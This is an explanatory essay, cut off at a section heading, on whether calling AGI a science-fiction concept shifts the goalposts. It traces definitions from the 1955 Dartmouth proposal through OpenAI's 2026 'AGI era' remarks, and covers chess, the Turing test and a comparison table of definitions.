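# Whether calling AGI a science-fiction or eschatological concept shifts the goalposts for general intelligence

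## The dispute, and what shifting the goalposts means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with general intelligence, one that can handle the wide range of mental tasks that people handle, including tasks it wasn't built for. Definitions differ on what else is required. Some require human-level skill and some require more. Others require the ability to work unsupervised, and a few require consciousness. Companies have written the term into charters and contracts, yet people who work in the field disagree about whether AGI arrived years ago, arrived in 2026, or is decades away, and about whether the term names anything a machine could be shown to have.

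The disagreement became unusually public on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) and Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (VentureBeat, 2026) both report the remark. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast, according to *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* dates Altman's remark to just days before the launch, but says only that he "reportedly"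 made it. He had expressed a similar opinion in the summer of 2025, when he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term" (Fortune, 2025).

Neither man was stating a formal company position. OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim to AGI (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). When a reporter asked Brockman whether the company was declaring that it had achieved AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack, quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The contract was with Microsoft, and a good deal of money had once depended on the term. Under the October 2025 version, Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's technology first in its products until OpenAI announced AGI, and a panel of experts would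 have had to verify the announcement. Nobody had a settled answer for how the panel would do that.

### Narrow, general and superhuman machines

For most of the history of AI, engineers built narrow systems. Each did one job, such as recognizing zip codes, detecting credit card fraud or filtering spam, and was useless for anything else. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gives these examples and explains that people began using the word "general" to contrast with such systems. The contrast was enough at the time because no existing machine came close to being general.

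Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, changed that. Engineers train them on a single task, predicting the next word in a passage of text. But doing this well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so users can ask the resulting system almost any question. Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced on these grounds in 2023 that AGI was already here.

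Their case depends on distinguishing generality from performance level, which discussions of AGI tend to conflate. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, and performance level is how well it does them, usually measured against people. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but completely narrow, while the first language models were general but barely articulate. A system can therefore improve on one dimension without improving on the other, and a phrase like "as smart as a person" doesn't specify either. It also doesn't specify the comparator, meaning the person or group the system is compared with. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised these problems with OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" when she spoke to Information Age, asking which humans it meant, what the system would be smarter at, and with what tools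 and memory.

Superintelligence (ASI), far up the performance scale, means a machine that greatly exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The researchers who pursued AGI in the 1990s, when the field was out of favour, expected machines to reach the human level and then surpass it. Ben Goertzel, one of them, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious. Anyone who equates AGI with superintelligence will naturally find the claim that AGI has arrived absurd.

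Nobody can measure general intelligence directly, so researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and treat the score as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. A school exam, for example, is a proxy for knowing chemistry. It works only as long as the only practical way to pass is to know some chemistry, so it stops working if the answers leak. Much of the dispute over Astra concerned the proxy ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. The model scored 99.9% or 62.7% depending on the harness, which is the software around it during the test.

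### Three complaints about the bar

The most familiar complaint is that the standard for intelligence keeps rising. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* begins with a friend of the author's who believes humanlike AI already exists. He argues that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike or better, and that only the standard has changed since. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar case on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2026. TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* reports him saying that ChatGPT had passed a test that had been the gold standard for some six decades, and that society failed to stop and appreciate it.

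Others think the standard for AGI is being lowered. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubted that Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and offered to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. If the term requires matching all human capabilities, then applying it to Astra weakens the term. According to Musser, the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and humans after each advance to keep them apart, but the leading laboratories are now trying to erase it.

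Others say there was never a bar for AGI. Johnson does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, but for a different reason from Walsh. She finds no stable definition or agreed measurement by which anyone could judge this. Altman's podcast remark, taken at face value, also puts him in this group. People who call AGI a science-fiction idea or a secular version of the end times belong in it too, though they add a claim about where the idea came from.

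These complaints are hard to reconcile. If there never was a standard, sceptics cannot have raised it and laboratories cannot have lowered it. Anyone who accuses either group of doing so has to show first that a particular person held a particular standard, and a surprising amount of the public argument skips this step.

### What the charge means

Shifting the goalposts means changing the criterion for success after seeing the result, without a reason independent of that result. Suppose a speaker holds that any machine that meets criterion C has general intelligence. The speaker raises the bar if, after a machine meets C, they demand a harder criterion, D, and the only reason to prefer D is that the machine has not met it yet. A speaker lowers the bar if they held that a machine must meet C but, when the machine falls short, accept an easier criterion because the machine can meet it.

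The definition is deliberately narrow. It applies only when a single speaker changes a criterion they really held, and does so only because they want a different verdict. Four other things look much the same to an observer.

People sometimes replace a proxy because it turned out not to measure the ability. The chemistry teacher who writes a new exam after the leak changes the criterion after seeing the results, and in a sense makes it harder, but she still wants to know the same thing about her pupils. Her reason for changing it would also hold no matter which pupils had done well.

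A vague term may also need a more precise definition as real cases get closer to meeting it. Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The vagueness did little harm while AI was far from all of them, since they lay in roughly the same direction. It would have remained mostly harmless if machines had improved evenly, from something like a preschooler to something like a PhD graduate, because they would then have met all the rival definitions at about the same time. Instead they improved unevenly, and by her account the best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. She imagines three people using the word in one conversation. One means a 2025 model with access to tools, another a machine that could run civilization without humans, and the third an artificial copy of the human brain, consciousness included.

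Somebody who used the word loosely in 2010 and now says more precisely what they meant has not contradicted themselves, because their earlier usage did not settle whether the word applies to the cases we now face. But the new definition has to agree with the old usage wherever that usage was clear. And because a vague word can usually be made precise in several ways, a speaker can still choose the definition that gives the answer they wanted, so the old word's vagueness does not excuse every new definition.

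Often people are using different definitions, and no one has changed their mind. Agüera y Arcas says that we got AGI when machines started to have language. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, says that a truly intelligent system would not need to devour the whole internet to learn. A reader who meets one view this year and the other next year may think the definition has changed, even if both men still hold the same views. By Toner's count, serious people claimed in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had been achieved, while other serious people kept saying that it was a decade or more away. The "we" in headlines about how we keep changing the definition hides this disagreement, because it makes many people with different views look like one inconsistent person.

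The last look-alike, the motte-and-bailey, does involve a single person. In this move, named by the philosopher Nicholas Shackel, a speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the challenger has gone. (The bailey is a castle's pleasant courtyard, and the motte is the cramped tower that its owner can defend.) The speaker holds two criteria all along and alternates between them, whereas somebody who shifts the goalposts replaces one criterion with another. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is a possible case. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that he greeted Astra with that announcement, in a post that also promoted Nvidia's processors, shortly after he had dismissed the term as effectively meaningless. Brockman's briefing followed a somewhat similar pattern. He suggested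 that we are in the AGI era, fell back on a "spiritual concept" when pressed for a formal declaration, and then welcomed everybody to the AGI era. More charitably, he may hold a private belief that he is not prepared to announce on his company's behalf. Huang's two remarks, made on different occasions, are also weak evidence of a habit.

Three questions help to separate the real offence from its neighbours.

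1. Did the speaker state the old criterion as sufficient? If someone said only that a general intelligence would have to pass a certain test, a machine that passes it has cleared one hurdle, and asking for more is no breach. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, is safe on this count. Its president, Greg Kamradt, pointed out after Astra's result that the foundation had said at the benchmark's launch that a top score would not be proof of AGI, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. For a charge of lowering the bar the question turns around, and becomes whether the speaker had called the old criterion necessary.

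2. Does the new criterion have an independent reason? A good reason is one that somebody could accept without knowing which machine had passed or failed. "It can do this and nothing else" is such a reason. "A machine did it, so it can't have taken intelligence" is not.

3. Would the speaker have accepted the new criterion beforehand? This one is harder, since it asks about something that did not happen. The best evidence is what the speaker, or people of the same school, wrote before the result came in.

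A speaker is shifting the goalposts if they gave a criterion as sufficient for general intelligence, have no independent reason for dropping it, and would have rejected the new criterion in advance. Real cases rarely meet all three conditions clearly.

### Chess and the AI effect

The accusation usually starts with chess, which had stood as a proxy for thinking. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and according to Scientific American, chess promptly lost its importance in discussions of intelligence. Writers had already described this pattern. Pamela McCorduck, in *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as play good checkers, critics said that it wasn't thinking. Douglas Hofstadter, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), quoted a saying he credited to the computer scientist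 Larry Tesler, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. This tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it is called the AI effect. Hofstadter's explanation, as Scientific American summarizes it, is that people downgrade the task to something mechanical in order to preserve humanity's distinction.

Some people came close to calling chess sufficient for general intelligence. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, among the founders of AI, wrote in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour. Hofstadter himself predicted in the same 1979 book that no program would beat everybody at chess while being only a chess player. He thought any program that good would have general intelligence, which made beating everybody at chess a published criterion for it.

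Deep Blue proved him wrong. It could only play chess, and it won by searching enormous numbers of positions every second. People had trusted chess as a proxy for general intelligence because humans who play it well tend to have planning, memory and judgement that are useful elsewhere. Deep Blue showed that a machine could have the skill without the rest. That is an independent reason to stop using the proxy, because anyone could confirm it by giving the machine a different task, regardless of who had won the match.

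Hofstadter's prediction comes close to settling the question of acceptance beforehand. He expected the champion program to be general, which suggests that he cared about generality and treated chess as a sign of it. Asked in 1979 about a machine that beat the world at chess but could not add up a grocery bill, he would probably have said that no such machine was possible. His mistake was a factual one about whether chess was a reliable proxy for generality. On this evidence, the retreat from chess mostly replaced a failed proxy, and the charge of goalpost-shifting against people like Hofstadter does not hold.

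Around the time of the Deep Blue matches, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought, and now realized that it didn't. This is a reasonable, even candid, remark about chess, but the same retreat is less innocent as a general rule. If a machine's success at a task always shows that the task needed no thought, then no success could ever count as evidence of thought, and the sceptic's position no longer depends on what machines do. The AI effect is therefore a real hazard, but it is a tendency in how people judge, and pointing to it does not show that any given revision was wrong. People who revised their view of chess after Deep Blue had a good reason to, since the machine could do nothing else.

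The thought experiment about 1995 has a related weakness. Imagining what people would have said then is a rough way to check whether they accepted a criterion beforehand, but it captures only their first impression. They would no doubt be astonished by a machine that converses fluently about science. They might judge it differently after using it for a month and finding where it breaks down, and considered criteria come from that kind of experience.

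### The Turing test

The Turing test is a harder case because Alan Turing offered it as more than a sign of something else. In 1950 he proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss. A judge exchanges text messages with a human and a machine, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell. Anyone who accepted the proposal as Turing made it had something close to a sufficient criterion.

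*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, published in 2025 by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego, follows this design closely. It reports two preregistered randomized experiments, one with undergraduates and the other with people recruited online. Each judge held two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then decided which was the human. If a machine were indistinguishable from a person, judges would choose it half the time. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that answers by rearranging the user's own words, 23% of the time.

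GPT-4.5 achieved the 73% when the researchers instructed it to take on the persona of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With only a basic instruction and no persona, it won 36%. Using a persona is fair, since Turing's game is one of imitation and a model that makes no effort to pass for a person is hardly playing it. Still, the same model, with the same general abilities, either beat the humans soundly or lost to them depending on a few paragraphs of instructions. This suggests that the score largely measures skill at impersonation over a short chat. ELIZA's result points the same way, since a program with no understanding of anything still persuaded 23% of the judges.

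There were independent reasons for wanting more than a pass on this test well before 2025. John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could produce perfect answers in Chinese without understanding a word of them, and in 1981 Ned Block described a machine that would pass by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Tougher versions of the test also predate the result. When Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil bet publicly in 2002 on whether a computer would pass by 2029, their rules gave each judge two hours with each candidate, whereas Jones and Bergen gave judges five minutes for both together. A sceptic who always shared Searle's or Block's view, or always had in mind a long interview like Kapor's, can discount the 73% result without shifting the goalposts.

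The charge does apply to anyone who treated a convincing conversation as the decisive test while no machine could manage one, then dropped the test once machines could and gave no other reason. It is unclear how many people did this. Scientific American notes that GPT-4.5's pass barely made the news and takes this as a sign of the rising bar, but public indifference is weak evidence that any individual went back on a commitment. It may also be unclear what the public was supposed to notice. Andreessen dates the fall of the test to ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, more than two years before the experiment with GPT-4.5. Turing mentioned five minutes of questioning in a forecast about the year 2000, but he never specified how long a judge should talk, how expert the judge should be, or what score would settle the matter.

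## How the definition of AGI changed from the 1950s to 2026

To show that the standard for AGI has changed, one has to know what it was before machines came close to meeting it. Over seventy years, people wrote many definitions under several names, and popular retellings have shortened some of them and misdated others. The exact wording matters because a change from "every task" to "most tasks" can determine whether a machine qualifies.

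### The aim before the name

The goal of building machines with general intelligence is decades older than the term AGI. In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues proposed a two-month, ten-man summer study at Dartmouth College in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the subject its name. They conjectured that people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

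The proposal states these as aims but gives no criterion for telling when a machine has achieved them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in 2018 that it doesn't describe what human intelligence is either. It does show that the founders wanted to include learning, self-improvement and creativity, but it leaves out physical action. According to Brooks, Turing had already left the body out in a 1948 paper, before the field had a name. Turing considered a machine that would imitate a whole person, but he thought the sensors and motors of his day might not be good enough, so he suggested starting with games, cryptography, translation and mathematics.

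Herbert Simon, another of the field's founders, came closer to stating a criterion. In a 1957 talk, he predicted that in a "visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". His better-known forecast is that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually quote it from *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), but Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts, dates it to 1960.

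Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting a human-level machine. In the same passage, Simon says that people would keep a comparative advantage in some work, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. The doubt seems only partly justified, because comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, and people can keep it even against machines that can do every job. Simon was distinguishing what machines could do from what it would be profitable to have them do. His criterion covers all work, including manual work, but doesn't specify how well the machine has to do it.

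Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth four, used the phrase "general intelligence" as early as 1961, when he said machines might surpass us in it within our lifetime. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributes to him a more vivid criterion, a machine that can read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* repeats it. Muehlhauser found good reasons not to rely on the quotation, since Minsky denied it and later said it was made up, and the *Life* article gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. A 1972 survey is better evidence of what people had in mind. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would have intelligence at the adult human level, and 42% expected it to take more than fifty years.

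Optimism faded in the 1970s, and researchers turned from general problem solvers to programs with expertise in one subject. Some of these were profitable, such as R1, which only configured computer orders but was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a leading figure in AI, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*). To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. His sample of these jobs includes paralegal, computer programmer, geographer, roofer's helper, dishwasher and home health aide. He expected some colleagues to protest that this was far too difficult, and replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" He would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of people's ordinary jobs that machines can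 do acceptably.

The word "acceptably" sets a modest standard for each job, but the test covers an enormous range of jobs. It doesn't require a single machine to do them all, so a large enough collection of narrow machines could pass. In an excerpt in *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a timeline compiled by the writer Jasmine Sun, Nilsson argues that researchers should instead build general-purpose, "educable" systems that can learn any of thousands of jobs.

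### From Gubrud to Goertzel

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. Gubrud used the term for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge. They must also be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence, from running a mine or a factory to piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. He added that they don't have to be modelled on the brain or be conscious.

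Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, was concerned with machines replacing people. People had always limited the scale of production and war, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless fights. His criterion describes a machine that would remove that limit. Sun's timeline quotes it without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look like a standard for human activity in general. Under the original wording, a machine that could run any factory and plan any battle might qualify even if it couldn't write a decent novel. The condition about complexity and speed also looks odd today, because it concerns the machinery rather than what it can do. Later definitions mostly dropped it.

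AI researchers overlooked Gubrud's paper and picked up the term elsewhere. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. He knew their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for better ideas. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term but preferred it to the alternatives. He learned of Gubrud's paper some years later.

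One alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing. Goertzel objected that its opposite, "weak AI", was a needlessly insulting name for something like Deep Blue. He also noted that philosophers already used "strong AI" for the thesis, named by John Searle, that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Using a different name avoided raising that question. Goertzel acknowledged defects in "AGI" too. He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence means.

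The 2005 book defines AGI, "loosely speaking", as AI systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", in a passage Sun quotes in *agi (disambiguation)*. These systems can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to handle problems they knew nothing about when they were built.

Under this definition, a fairly modest machine could qualify if it governed itself and kept learning, but a brilliant machine whose abilities were fixed when it left the laboratory could not. The definition doesn't compare machines with humans or mention jobs or bodies. The standard "as good as a person at everything" comes from Simon's and Nilsson's criteria, which had other names, rather than from the original meaning of AGI.

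The term also distinguished one group of researchers from the rest of the field. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that it became popular among researchers who thought the field had narrowed too much around the turn of the century and wanted to return to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, considers the term pejorative because it implied that everyone else's research was frivolous. Brooks similarly objected that general intelligence had been the goal of AI researchers all along, and described AGI as the name of a small spin-off whose journal had published 47 papers in ten years.

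Even this small community had more than one test for AGI. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists several. In the coffee test, a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who predicted in 2007 that nobody would ever build such a robot. Goertzel's robot college student test, from 2012, requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes in the same way as humans and earn a degree. MIRI thought the student test was probably harder than the coffee test, and Nilsson's employment test harder still. For a language model, which has no body, coursework is easier than making coffee, so a machine might pass one test and fail another, although no machine was close to doing so in 2013.

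### The definitions multiply

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" in a survey of experts published in 2014 because they feared it would associate their questionnaire with certain groups or opinions. They used "high-level machine intelligence" instead, and defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In a 2016 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues kept that name but applied it to unaided machines that can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This standard was much higher, since it covered every task instead of most professions and required machines to beat workers on both quality and price instead of matching a typical human. But no machine in 2016 was near either standard, so nobody can have raised it to avoid admitting that a machine had met the earlier one.

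Some later definitions are economic, following Simon and Nilsson. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Others focus on learning skills and are closer to Goertzel and Pennachin's. François Chollet's 2019 definition measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice. Still others are graded. *Levels of AGI*, by Google DeepMind researchers, replaces the single threshold with a series of levels.

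Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy moved furthest from the original idea in 2016, when he defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He deliberately included systems that lack many human abilities, so a machine could be transformative without being general if it did one immensely important thing. A general machine might also change too little to count as transformative, for example if it cost too much to run.

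Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave up the term as well. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, as Sun's timeline excerpts it, he complained that AGI had gathered "a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype", and described "powerful AI" instead. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. It can use everything available to a remote worker, including video, a keyboard and the internet, more skillfully than the most capable humans. It can independently complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developers can run millions of copies, which work separately or together at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei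 summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The last part of this list concerns the supply of computers as much as the machine's intelligence. If a chip shortage allowed only ten copies to run, the same model would no longer qualify, though it would be just as intelligent. Learning was central in 2005, but this list doesn't require powerful AI to learn anything after training, apart from absorbing information quickly.

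The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about language models, defined AGI in May 2023. He restates his definition in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, saying that AGI has to be "flexible and general", and at least as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence. In 2025 Altman wrote that by AGI OpenAI generally means "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields".

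### The definitions side by side

A dash in the table means that the wording doesn't mention the condition.

| Definition | Comparator | Range of tasks | Learning | Autonomy | Physical action | Economic or historical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy and colleagues, 1955 (an aim) | Humans | Every feature of intelligence | Yes, with self-improvement | — | — | — |
| Simon, 1960 | "A man" | Any work | — | — | Yes, as part of work | — |
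| Gubrud, 1997 | The human brain | Nearly all industrial and military operations | Acquires general knowledge | Implied | Implied, as in piloting | Can replace people in industry and war |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2005 | None | A variety of complex problems | New problems, unknown at creation | Self-control | — | — |
| Nilsson, 2005 | Acceptable work in each job | Jobs people ordinarily do | Recommended, not required | — | Yes | Fraction of jobs machines can do |
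| Müller and Bostrom, 2014 | Typical human | Most professions | — | — | Implied | — |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Human workers | Every task | — | Unaided | Implied | Cheaper than workers |
| Karnofsky, 2016 | None | Any | — | — | — | At least an industrial revolution |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | Better than humans | Most economically valuable work | — | High | — | Counts tasks by economic value |
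| Chollet, 2019 | None | A stated scope | Efficiency of learning is the measure | — | — | — |
| *Levels of AGI*, 2023 | Human skill, in grades | Wide range of nonphysical tasks | Includes learning new skills | Not required | Excluded | Not required |
| Marcus, 2023 | Human resourcefulness and reliability | "Flexible and general" | — | — | Only in his examples | — |
| Amodei, 2024 | Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields, all remote work | — | Up to weeks | Only by remote control | — |
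| Altman, 2025 | Human level | "Many fields" | — | — | — | — |

One definition is clearly stricter than another if it requires at least as much in every column and more in at least one. Few pairs in the table can be ranked this way. Grace's version of high-level machine intelligence is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's. Altman's wording is looser than the charter's because it requires human-level performance rather than outperforming humans, refers to many fields rather than most valuable work, and doesn't mention autonomy. This is the clearest case in the table of a standard being lowered, although according to Sun's timeline OpenAI still had the charter wording on its site, so the company was using two standards at once.

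For most other pairs of definitions, a system could meet either one without meeting the other. An AI that spends weeks proving theorems but can't wash a dish could be powerful AI in Amodei's sense, but it would fail Nilsson's test. A workforce of robots with average skill in every trade would pass Nilsson's test but fall far short of Amodei's Nobel Prize standard. Some definitions raised the standard of performance, others narrowed the range of tasks, and only some required the ability to learn, so AGI did not become consistently harder or easier to achieve. Comparing Simon's "man" with Amodei's Nobel Prize winner makes the standard appear to have risen, while comparing "any work" with "many fields" makes it appear to have fallen.

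The column for physical action is the most likely to show a standard that was lowered because machines kept failing to meet it. Mitchell told *Scientific American* that common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) finds the exclusion of physical tasks from *Levels of AGI* especially puzzling, because such tasks are no harder to test than the others. It argues that any choice of this kind reflects a view about which abilities are valuable, even when researchers present it as technical.

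However, paralysis does not make a person less intelligent, which is a reason to leave physical abilities out of the definition whether or not robots have them. Someone could have accepted that reason in 1955, when the Dartmouth list contained nothing physical. A person would be lowering the bar if they first required AGI to do all human work and then dropped manual work, such as dishwashing, because robots could not do it. Mitchell describes a drift in common usage and does not name anyone who did this.

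Sun concludes that definitions have "inched toward the measurable, practical, and achievable". This describes Altman's wording well but Amodei's badly, because Amodei's standard is about as demanding as any in the table. Nilsson proposed a measurable, job-based standard in 2005, so such standards did not start with the companies now selling AI.

### Was the meaning ever clear?

Marcus thinks the disagreement has been exaggerated. He writes that the definition of AGI, though imperfect, has been "reasonably clear" for a long time, and that the trouble comes from people who keep redefining it. He reports that Goertzel and Legg both accepted his 2023 definition, as did Peter Voss, who probably coined the term independently. Around the same time, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed concrete tests as part of a bet offered to Elon Musk. The tests included following the plot and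 the characters' motives in a film or novel, cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form a computer can check.

Musser writes that "by some older definitions, we reached AGI several years ago", but that by others, today's systems still lack essential faculties. If the old meaning had been clear enough to settle cases, the older definitions would classify a given machine the same way.

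Marcus's evidence is weaker than it looks because it all dates from 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Approval from the people who spread the term carries some weight. But Goertzel approved a definition that compared AGI with human intelligence, although the definition in his own book did not, and he told Musser that the human level is arbitrary. His approval suggests that he thought the definition was a fair summary, but it doesn't show that researchers had been using it as a criterion for twenty years.

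The dates also fit poorly with Marcus's claim that there has been "a lot of mission creep" since early 2023, when OpenAI defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". His first example is OpenAI's charter, which dates from 2018, and economic criteria go back to Simon. Marcus does give a good reason to think the economic definition is poor, though not that it is new. Companies could in principle replace every job, one at a time, with a separate specialized system, and the result would be impressive without being general.

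Musser's claim is also too broad. Language models most clearly satisfied an older description of generality from 2011, when Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that existing AI lacked generality and was competent only in a single, restricted domain. By 2023 a chatbot could discuss law, write verse and debug a program, so it had much of the generality they said was missing. But it was still far from being able to do Simon's "any work" or all the jobs on Nilsson's list. It partly met Goertzel and Pennachin's definition. It could solve a great variety of problems, including many that nobody had trained it on, but its self-understanding and self-control were doubtful at best.

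Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed in 2023 that the leading models could competently perform almost any information task that people can do in words and whose result can be measured. Marcus disagreed, because the models still invented facts when asked for a biography and made illegal chess moves.

Marcus is right that the definition had a stable core. The people who popularized the term wanted a machine with broad competence, rather than skill at one thing, that could cope with novelty. Those requirements excluded R1 and Deep Blue, but they don't specify how broad or how skilled a machine has to be, or whether it has to keep learning.

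### Old conditions and late additions

Most of what sceptics now demand had been published well before late 2022. The aims at Dartmouth included breadth, learning and creativity. The requirement to work at a human standard, including in manual work, comes from Simon and Nilsson, and Goertzel and Pennachin asked for autonomy and the ability to learn to solve unforeseen problems. Bach's complaint that today's systems need far too much data has a precedent in Chollet's 2019 measure, although this doesn't prove that Bach held the view then.

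Goertzel told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Researchers in the field have long required creativity for general intelligence, but Goertzel's published definition doesn't include it. He could reply that a machine without creativity will fail at truly new problems, which would make his complaint consistent with what he wrote in 2005.

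Marcus made reliability an explicit requirement in 2023, but it was arguably implicit from the start. Nilsson required machines to do each job acceptably, and a paralegal who invents court cases does not meet that standard. Nobody stressed reliability in 2005 because no machine could then write a fluent legal brief that cited invented cases.

Requiring AGI to match the best human experts is harder to defend. Before language models, definitions usually compared machines with an ordinary person, such as Simon's "man", the adult in the 1972 survey or Müller and Bostrom's typical human. The higher standard existed under a different name. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Gubrud also foresaw machines that people could copy in huge numbers, but as a consequence of building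 AGI, not a condition for it. Amodei combines such demands but gives the result a new name, so he is not shifting the goalposts. Someone who had always accepted a typical human as the comparator would be shifting them if they now used Amodei's list to deny that a machine has AGI.

There is even less reason to think that the original meaning of AGI included consciousness. Gubrud said in 1997 that the systems he described wouldn't need to be conscious, and Goertzel decided against the name "strong AI" partly because it was already used in a debate about whether machines have minds.

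## AGI as a science-fiction concept

The label "science fiction" covers three separate claims about AGI: that the idea came from fiction, that nothing real matches it, and that it is a bundle of traits taken from fictional machines, which talk, have feelings and a will of their own, and quite often turn on their makers. Critics who use the label often have the third claim in mind. People who first saw thinking machines in films will probably expect them to be conscious, but Gubrud wrote in 1997 that the machines he was describing wouldn't need to be.

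None of these claims implies the others. Moon landings appeared in novels before they happened. Phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off, came from scientists but never existed. Pirates were real, but much of the popular image of them comes from *Treasure Island*.

### Where the idea came from

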